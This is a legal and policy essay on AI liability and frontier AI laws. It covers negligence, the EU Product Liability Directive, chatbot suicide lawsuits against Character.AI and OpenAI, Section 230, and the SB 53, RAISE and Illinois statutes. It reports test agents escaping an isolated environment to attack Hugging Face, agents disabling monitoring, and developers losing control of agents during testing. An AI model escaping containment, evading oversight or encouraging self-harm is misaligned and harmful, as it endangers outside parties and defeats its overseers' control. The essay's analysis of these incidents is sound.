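British ministers relied mainly on existing duties to regulate AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2022 government paper that proposed to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with a diagnostic program, the financial regulator with a bank's lending model, and the data protection regulator with personal information. Ministers asked these regulators to act lightly and focus on real rather than hypothetical dangers.

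The approach is attractive because a medical regulator, for example, already knows how a bad diagnosis harms a patient, and Parliament doesn't have to define AI. But the government admitted in 2021 that regulators might contradict each other or overlap, and four of them had already set up a forum to coordinate.

A more serious problem is that no regulator was responsible for the development of general-purpose models. A bank can test a model before using it, but it cannot retrain the model or find out everything the developer knows. Road law had the same weakness when drivers owed a duty of care and manufacturers did not. A regulator that governs only the use of AI also has no obvious role if a model does damage during testing.

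Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor AI's risks, and the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models. It had not done so by mid-2025, when Ritchie and colleagues were writing. They recommended a new regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from broad principles instead of detailed rules.

### Europe's law on defective software

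The European Union has extended an old duty by statute. Manufacturers in Europe have been strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

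An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A developer also stays responsible for defects that appear later if it still controls the product, for example through updates. That suits AI much better than the old rule, which generally covered only defects present when the manufacturer released the product.

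The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Congress did something similar in 1838 when it made a steamboat explosion evidence of negligence.

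Only individuals can claim under the directive, though, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of personal data files. A company cannot claim for lost business. The directive also does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Developers also have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though a member state can remove this defence. This could matter for frontier models, which often surprise their developers. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a dangerous ability, and a claimant might answer that better testing would have found it.

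The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Each country's own law still governs those claims.

### The chatbot cases

Most American cases testing these duties so far have involved harm to users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Her claims included negligence and products liability, and she argued that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and keep children attached to them.

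In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Garcia still had to prove her case, and causation was probably the hardest element. American courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. She would also have had to separate the effects of the design from those of the words, which has already proved difficult in the social media cases. According to a report that Ramakrishnan cites, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, so no jury or appeals court tested Conway's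 ruling.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions about a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released the model without enough safety testing. Their claims include strict products liability, negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI has replied that Adam had long been at risk, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. Causation will again be difficult to prove.

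*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many later cases against OpenAI have joined a single coordinated proceeding in California. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Holding a developer liable is harder still for a victim who never used the chatbot. One woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

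American law seldom requires one person to prevent another's crime. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient who threatens someone. A chatbot company can read far more conversations than any therapist, but its staff see very few of them. If courts extend these exceptions to OpenAI, they will have to decide how closely it should watch its users.

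### Whether Section 230 protects a model's output

Section 230 probably does not shield developers from liability for what their chatbots write. The immunity covers only information provided by someone else, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. When a model composes a reply, its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for the content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during argument in a 2023 case against Google, and the law's two original sponsors have said they don't think it covers generative AI.

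The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and developers can argue that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's instructions. A search assistant that copies a libel word for word from a website looks much more like the services Congress had in mind, but that comparison no longer holds if the assistant introduces the libel itself when rewriting the passage.

The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. That defence would remain available even if every court refused to apply Section 230. Neither defence is much help to a developer whose agent has broken into a computer, because the victim is not complaining about anything the agent published.

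### Asking judges to control development

In the second half of 2026, governments and campaigners began using the old duties to change how companies develop frontier models. Nobody had tried this in a chatbot case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified.

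California Attorney General Bonta relies on two old duties in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Businesses may not mislead the public, and he alleges that OpenAI did so by promising strict controls on testing that it did not have. He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a very old category that covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers.

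The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. Bonta can compare the promises with what happened, and he does not have to prove that any particular customer lost money. For the nuisance claim, he has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The known break-ins hurt particular organisations, so he needs to persuade the court that OpenAI's testing threatens everyone who depends on a computer network. California's courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

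Four nonprofits had sued four days before Bonta did, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. They want a court order against further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their claim also rests on the unfair competition law, and they say the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's list of the practices they consider unlawful includes building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

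The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on warnings from AI company executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such remarks are good evidence that the companies know of the danger, but do not establish that a particular practice breaks the law.

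Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, a requirement that California's voters added in 2004. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff and money to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Winning an order to stop the practice is probably harder. Judges usually want strong evidence that a future harm is close before they forbid the activity. California's courts can also decline to issue orders under this law that would involve them in complicated economic policy, and an order stopping several of the world's richest companies from developing their main product would be an extreme example.

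Other states have asked for something narrower. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, mainly over claims that ChatGPT was safe. They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. If these suits succeed, judges will be using laws that normally apply after a wrong to restrict AI development in advance.

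### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is a good test of the old duties because nobody had bought the models that caused it. OpenAI was evaluating agents built on experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but hundreds of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

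Hugging Face is the clearest victim. It had to investigate the attack and secure its systems, and its users may have had reason to worry about their own work. No one appears to have suffered a physical injury. If Hugging Face sued for its costs, its first claim would be negligence.

OpenAI probably owed some duty of care to outsiders whom its tests could foreseeably harm. The care required should rise with the danger, as it did for electric companies, and these models were good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. A reasonable developer would at least have checked that the environment was secure, monitored the agents and been able to stop them quickly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for testing and ignored or missed signs weeks earlier that agents had escaped.

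OpenAI's point about other labs would not be a complete defence. Since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, American judges have accepted that an entire industry can be careless. If every lab knew of the problem, the danger was also easier to foresee. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI could still dispute foreseeability and causation, or blame weak security at Hugging Face.

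The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Negligence law protects people and their property but usually does not compensate purely economic loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Nearby businesses that lost customers could not recover the lost income in negligence because the leak had not damaged their property.

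Hugging Face might argue that the agents damaged its servers or data. This argument is stronger if the agents destroyed files than if they only read them, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Economic loss can sometimes support a claim where the parties already had dealings. Chisholm cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada negligent in 2024 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. But that claimant was a customer who had relied on what the airline told him, whereas Hugging Face had not relied on these agents for anything.

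Laws against hacking cover the cost of responding to a break-in, but they mostly require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and the Act excludes claims over negligently designed software. Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill would address this gap.

| Legal route | Advantage for Hugging Face | Main obstacle |
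|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Applies even though OpenAI never sold the models | Economic loss usually doesn't count |
| American products liability | May not require proof of carelessness | No sale or distribution |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Helps claimants prove a defect | Companies cannot claim |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Covers the cost of responding | Requires intentional access |
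| Public nuisance | A judge can order changes | A private party needs a special injury of its own |

A well-known company with good security staff could therefore have suffered a serious attack, known exactly where it came from, and still struggled to recover its costs. California can avoid some of these problems because a state can sue without having lost money itself. But the state's strongest claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a developer that had promised less would be harder to sue.

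### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for basing AI liability on negligence is that products liability struggles with models that aren't sold, including models a company tests or uses internally, stolen weights, and many open-source releases. It also struggles when a developer gives a dangerous model to someone who obviously shouldn't have it, because the model may work exactly as intended. Negligence can apply in all these cases because it covers conduct of any kind.

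His second reason concerns benefits that the developer does not collect. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would prevent $900 million of damage and help criminals cause $300 million, while earning its developer $100 million. If the developer were strictly liable for the crimes, a release would lose it $200 million, so it would not release the model. Society would then lose a net benefit of $600 million. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable. The main objection to negligence is that the developer would then owe the victims of the crimes nothing.

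He accepts that current negligence law leaves two serious gaps. A careless developer's AI sales agent might defraud a customer, or its chatbot might talk to a child in a sexual way and cause severe distress. Courts generally recognise no duty to avoid negligently causing economic or emotional harm of this kind. He would create such a duty for cases where the model does something that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have a good claim.

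The other gap concerns proof. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, the family may have to pay experts to search for a mistake in how the company trained or tested the chatbot. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a model's clearly flawed behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could infer carelessness but would not have to. He also mentions a stronger version that would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

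The doctrine would work well for behaviour that careful developers can prevent. It is harder to justify if models sometimes behave badly however careful the developer is, because bad behaviour is then weak evidence of carelessness. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. A court could respond that running a test nobody knows how to contain is itself careless. If the court did not, the victim would bear the loss, as some people injured by electric current did.

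### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, would make the developer pay in that situation. His *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027, argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. American law already imposes strict liability on uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Training a frontier model might qualify, since few companies do it.

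In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify something the developer should have done, and judges can assess a missing safeguard more easily than a decision to spend too little on safety research or to build a model too soon. Strict liability has the advantage of giving developers a reason to consider all of these choices, whether or not a court could evaluate them.

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, as Shavell pointed out about disasters. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a larger risk. For example, a firm worth $20 billion might do testing that has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The firm could not pay $180 billion of that, which is an expected shortfall of $180 million a year. If the same testing has a 10 percent annual chance of a break-in that costs the victim $10 million, a court could charge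 the firm for the larger risk by adding $1.8 billion to the award for each break-in.

That would give the firm a strong reason to be careful while it could still pay. But the extra award is 180 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional. A trial court would also need to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. And the firm might learn to prevent small break-ins without making a large disaster less likely.

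### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule can suit every use of AI. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the setting and the type of harm. For instance, a self-driving car that hits someone is easier to treat as a product than an AI adviser that gives a bad answer. They also think a blanket immunity for AI modelled on Section 230 would usually be unworkable.

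Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic about proof than many scholars. They argue that most tort law does not depend on explaining why a model did what it did, which people often worry nobody can do. A court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a safer design was available, without reconstructing the model's reasoning. This is persuasive for chatbots and cars, though a claimant may still need to understand the model well enough to show that another design would have worked.

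Basing a developer's duties on the task its model performs gives up some of the certainty of a single rule. The same model can write software, advise a patient and negotiate a contract, so its developer might owe a different duty for each. Courts already handle this with people, since a doctor owes different duties when driving and when treating patients. But a doctor usually knows which role applies, while a developer may not know what its model is doing.

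Chisholm wants lawmakers to rely on all these kinds of existing law before writing more. Like Dickinson, he doubts regulators and trusts courts, and he adds that many feared harms never arrive. He would support a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers named the danger, showed why current law fell short and fitted the rule to the danger. That test is sensible, and the case for a rule on agents that escape during internal testing comes close to meeting it. The danger is specific and has already appeared, and the table above lists the gaps in the law.

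### When research becomes evidence

Ramakrishnan's most important criticism, which applies to every form of liability, is that it can discourage developers from investigating risks. An investigation produces documents that a claimant can later use to show that the developer knew of a risk, so a developer that never investigates has less to disclose. Because society depends on these companies to find the dangers in their own models, he considers liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

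Under negligence law, a developer's failure to run an obvious test may itself be careless. But the claimant must then prove what the test would have found, which is difficult if nobody ran it.

The suits against OpenAI show how a company's disclosures can be used against it in court. Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public material and heavily redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and shared information with his office. Bonta's complaint gives company lawyers good reason to urge caution, but nobody has measured whether the threat of lawsuits has made any developer investigate less.

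Legislatures have dealt with this problem in other fields. American courts generally do not admit evidence of repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Federal law also keeps National Transportation Safety Board accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incident reports could protect the investigation while leaving victims free to prove the facts in other ways.

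### How the existing duties do on the four tests

Negligence law covers developers, their customers and models that nobody has sold. But existing duties don't cover much of the economic harm AI can cause, which is the main kind of harm from fraud and hacking, and AI agents are well suited to both. Britain's regulators can reach businesses that use AI more easily than the companies that build it. The EU directive covers those companies, but only for certain injuries to individuals.

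The duty of reasonable care should require more of developers as models become more capable, even without a new statute. Courts have issued too few judgments so far to show whether it has. Settlements such as the one in *Garcia* compensate families but leave other developers unsure what the law requires. Models can also become much more capable in the time it takes to try one case.

Enforcement works best when the victim can trace the harm, as Hugging Face could. Someone whose money disappears after an unknown agent breaks into a bank may never learn which company to sue. No court could collect the damages from a catastrophe, and insurance may not cover them. The nonprofits quote a financial filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

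The costs are hard to estimate while so many cases are pending. OpenAI must defend similar claims in nine state courts, which could rule differently on the same chatbot. After Florida asked for outside oversight in September, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the break-in alone would have given it reason to. A large developer can afford all of this, but a small one might withdraw a useful model instead of paying lawyers to find out whether releasing it was reasonable.

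## New frontier AI laws and their fit with existing duties

Negligence law does not require a frontier developer to tell anyone about a dangerous model before the model hurts somebody. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute to fill that gap, and all three make large developers publish their plans for avoiding a catastrophe, follow those plans and report serious incidents. None of the statutes lets an official stop a release because a model looks unsafe.

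### California's two attempts

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down completely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research organisation, counted developer liability among the bill's most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

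California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased weights. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision,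 or escaping control. The suicides in the chatbot lawsuits fall outside this definition.

The law covers models that nobody has sold, which are hard to reach through products liability. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from using models internally.

But the statute does not say how safe a model has to be. A company could comply by publishing and following a lenient threshold for danger. It could later change its promises, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature wrote in the statute's opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but those findings create no duty.

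The reporting rule is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe as defined above. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in this way.

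Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the section on fines does not mention these developers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way of gathering evidence for later rules. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma if the information arrives in time. The Office of Emergency Services is due to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents in January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

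### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed from California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word.

The law adds a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will also recommend changes to the law every year from 2028.

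Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor each year to examine their internal controls and their compliance with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it in negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

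The audit tests whether a company has followed its own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak one. The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and any payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is a milder form of the problem Congress had with steamboat inspectors.

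| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
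| Largest fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for those fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Other legislatures seem to agree, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

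### The European Union's AI Act

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together bring the United States surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The state laws cover many of the same activities, but the EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks, while the state laws mostly require them to describe how they plan to do so and then follow those plans.

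The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and give information to businesses that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk because of what it can do.

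These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk uses. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and are now due by December 2027. Those for AI inside products such as medical devices were due in August 2027 and are now due by August 2028. The Commission proposed the later dates in November 2025. The EU therefore regulated the developers of general-purpose models before many of the businesses that use them, the reverse of Britain's approach.

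### How a cost test lets models escape

SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. In 2024 the two thresholds covered roughly the same models. But computing was getting cheaper, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that a 10^26-operation model costing about $155 million to train in 2024 would cost only $31 million by 2029.

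If the price fell at a steady rate, it would drop about 28 percent a year, to $112 million in 2025 and $81 million in 2026. A company that trained the same model in 2026 would be exempt, even though the model was just as capable and dangerous. By 2029, $100 million would pay for about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would in effect have tripled the computing threshold without a legislative vote.

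Officials could not have corrected this, because the state agency that could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 had no power to lower the cost threshold. An earlier draft would have covered the cheaper models, since it applied to any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected.

New York nearly made the same mistake. The original RAISE Act combined the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version replaced the cost test with a threshold of $500 million in company revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Revenue tends to rise as an industry grows, so a fixed threshold will probably cover more companies over time. Legislators could instead have kept the cost test and covered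 any model that met either test.

### Computing power, capability, size or use

The remaining threshold, 10^26 operations, is a proxy for danger, much as the use of genetic engineering was in Europe's crop laws. It is practical because a developer knows roughly how many operations training will use before it starts, and an outsider can estimate the number from the chips involved. But better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a narrow model may need very few. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, or 0.3 percent of the threshold. Lindsey imagines a smaller model trained only on what someone would need to build a weapon. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that small, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

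A capability trigger would apply the law to any model that could do something dangerous, such as plan a serious cyberattack. This targets the danger directly, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until after training, and perhaps not even then. The developer usually runs the tests, so a company that tests badly might escape the law. Officials would also have to keep writing new tests as models became too capable for the old ones.

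Another option is to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes. It notes that American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. This approach would cover research, internal testing and security as well as finished models. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model, a gap that California's legislature acknowledged when it wrote that such companies might need additional legislation.

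In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, because AI is already used throughout the economy and developers cannot manage those risks alone. That is true when a hospital relies on a faulty diagnosis, but regulating only the use of AI would not cover a model that escapes during testing. Britain's approach has the same gap.

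SB 53 bases a developer's duties on both computing power and company size. This keeps most of the burden off small firms, but a rich company whose only model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under the law, however capable the model is. A capability test could serve as a backstop, as it does in Europe, while most developers could still tell from computing power in advance whether the law covers them.

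The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad legal definition of frontier AI will burden fairly harmless models. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in the state's law. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature still has to pass any change.

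### The proposals of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI agents had broken into several organisations, and some supporters of transparency wanted much stricter rules. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

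Newsom also wanted to go beyond the law he had signed. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes his November 18 plan for baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a limit on self-improving AI, and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency. Baseline standards would fix SB 53's main weakness, which is that developers can decide for themselves how much safety is enough.

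Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push in the Senate for the kind of liability in Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill. Such liability would apply after harm occurs and would not give any official the power to intervene during a dangerous training run.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, since Samuel Insull also asked for regulation and profited from it. Compulsory testing costs a large company proportionately less than a small one, and inside evaluators may come to depend on the companies they evaluate. But Insull's plan gave each electric company an exclusive territory, whereas Amodei's would let the government stop his own company's most important work. A company that expected to control the regulator would be unlikely to seek that.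 Whether the plan protected established companies would depend largely on details such as whether small developers were exempt and who appointed the evaluators.

Law professor Zephyr Teachout attacked the industry's proposals on different grounds in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, September 2026). She argues that AI companies want a special regulator, preemption of state law and immunity from antitrust law because all three would free them from ordinary law. She traces this to Section 230, which she says led technology companies to expect their own rules. She also thinks companies find it much easier to control a new regulator than an old body of law.

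Teachout prefers to have many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private claimants, because a company that captures one federal agency still faces the others. She also supports new safety laws if they add to the old duties "instead of trading old laws for new ones". The history of broadband supports her worry about relying on one agency, and Section 230 shows how hard it can be to restore a duty once companies have grown without it.

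She is less convincing on how well liability prevents catastrophes. She argues that investors won't finance a product that could bring enormous lawsuits, so companies won't build it. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have the same reason as Shavell's underfunded firm to neglect the worst outcomes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, has replied that liability is no argument against regulation. He is right that a country can have both, as the history of car safety shows. Teachout's own proposal includes both, but she makes a good argument against pairing a regulator with immunity from lawsuits. Legislators who want Amodei's tests can meet that objection by stating in the same statute that people may still sue.

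### One injury under four kinds of statute

A legislature can combine a new statute with existing liability in four main ways. It can set a minimum standard and let lawsuits continue, treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, protect compliant companies from liability, or preempt state law.

Suppose a customer uses a newly released model to run an agent. The agent, unsupervised, breaks into a hospital group's computers and disrupts treatment, seriously injuring 120 patients. Each patient loses $3 million, or $360 million in total. The developer had published its framework, followed it and filed every report. But it had not run a $2 million annual check that was common among its competitors and would have prevented the attack. The chance of such an attack in any year had been 5 percent.

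If the statute sets only a minimum, the patients can sue for negligence and argue that a reasonable developer would have run the check. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of winning. The developer's expected liability is then 5 percent of $216 million, or $10.8 million a year, and the check is well worth its cost. California and New York both chose this approach by leaving other legal duties and remedies in place, and the version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed has the same clause. The patients cannot sue for a violation of New York's RAISE Act itself, but they could still try to use a company's failure to keep a promise in its framework as evidence of carelessness.

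The second kind of statute lets the developer show the jury that it complied, as evidence that it was careful. American courts usually allow this anyway, but a legislature could go further and presume that a compliant company was careful unless the patients prove otherwise. If that cut the patients' chance of winning to 40 percent, the expected liability would fall to $7.2 million a year, still more than the cost of the check. The presumption is fair if the statute sets a demanding standard. Under a law like SB 53, where the company writes its own framework, compliance is weak evidence of care.

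The liability shield is a bigger step. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would excuse a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol. In this example, the developer would save $2 million a year by leaving out the check and would probably owe the patients nothing, because failing to run a check is usually careless rather than reckless.

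The bill would also treat larger disasters more leniently. Its shield covers only critical harms, defined as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. If the same attack injured 120 patients, the developer would owe nothing, but if it injured 99 and did little property damage, the developer could owe $297 million.

A liability shield gives companies a reason to publish their safety plans voluntarily and makes their legal costs easier to predict. But it is hard to justify when companies set their own level of safety. It could also give developers another reason not to investigate risks, since recklessness usually depends on knowing of the danger.

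The effect of preemption depends on what Congress displaces. If a federal law replaced only state AI statutes, the patients could sue as before. If it also replaced state negligence law, they would have only the remedies that Congress provided, which might be none. A federal regulator could still order the developer to run the check, which would protect patients better than a lawsuit after the attack. But if the regulator had not thought of the check, nobody would have a legal reason to insist on it. An unclear statute could leave judges to decide which claims survive, as they did in *Geier*.

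| What the statute does | Can the patients sue for negligence? | Expected yearly liability without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a minimum | Yes | $10.8 million |
| Presumes that a compliant company was careful | Yes, but they must overcome the presumption | $7.2 million |
| Shields compliant companies | No, unless the company was reckless or worse | Close to zero |
| Preempts state liability law | No, unless Congress allows it | Whatever Congress provides |

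Treating compliance with frontier AI laws as a minimum is the best default, because legislators do not yet know enough to be confident that compliance makes a model safe. Giving compliance more weight would make sense once officials set standards that independent evaluators can test.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

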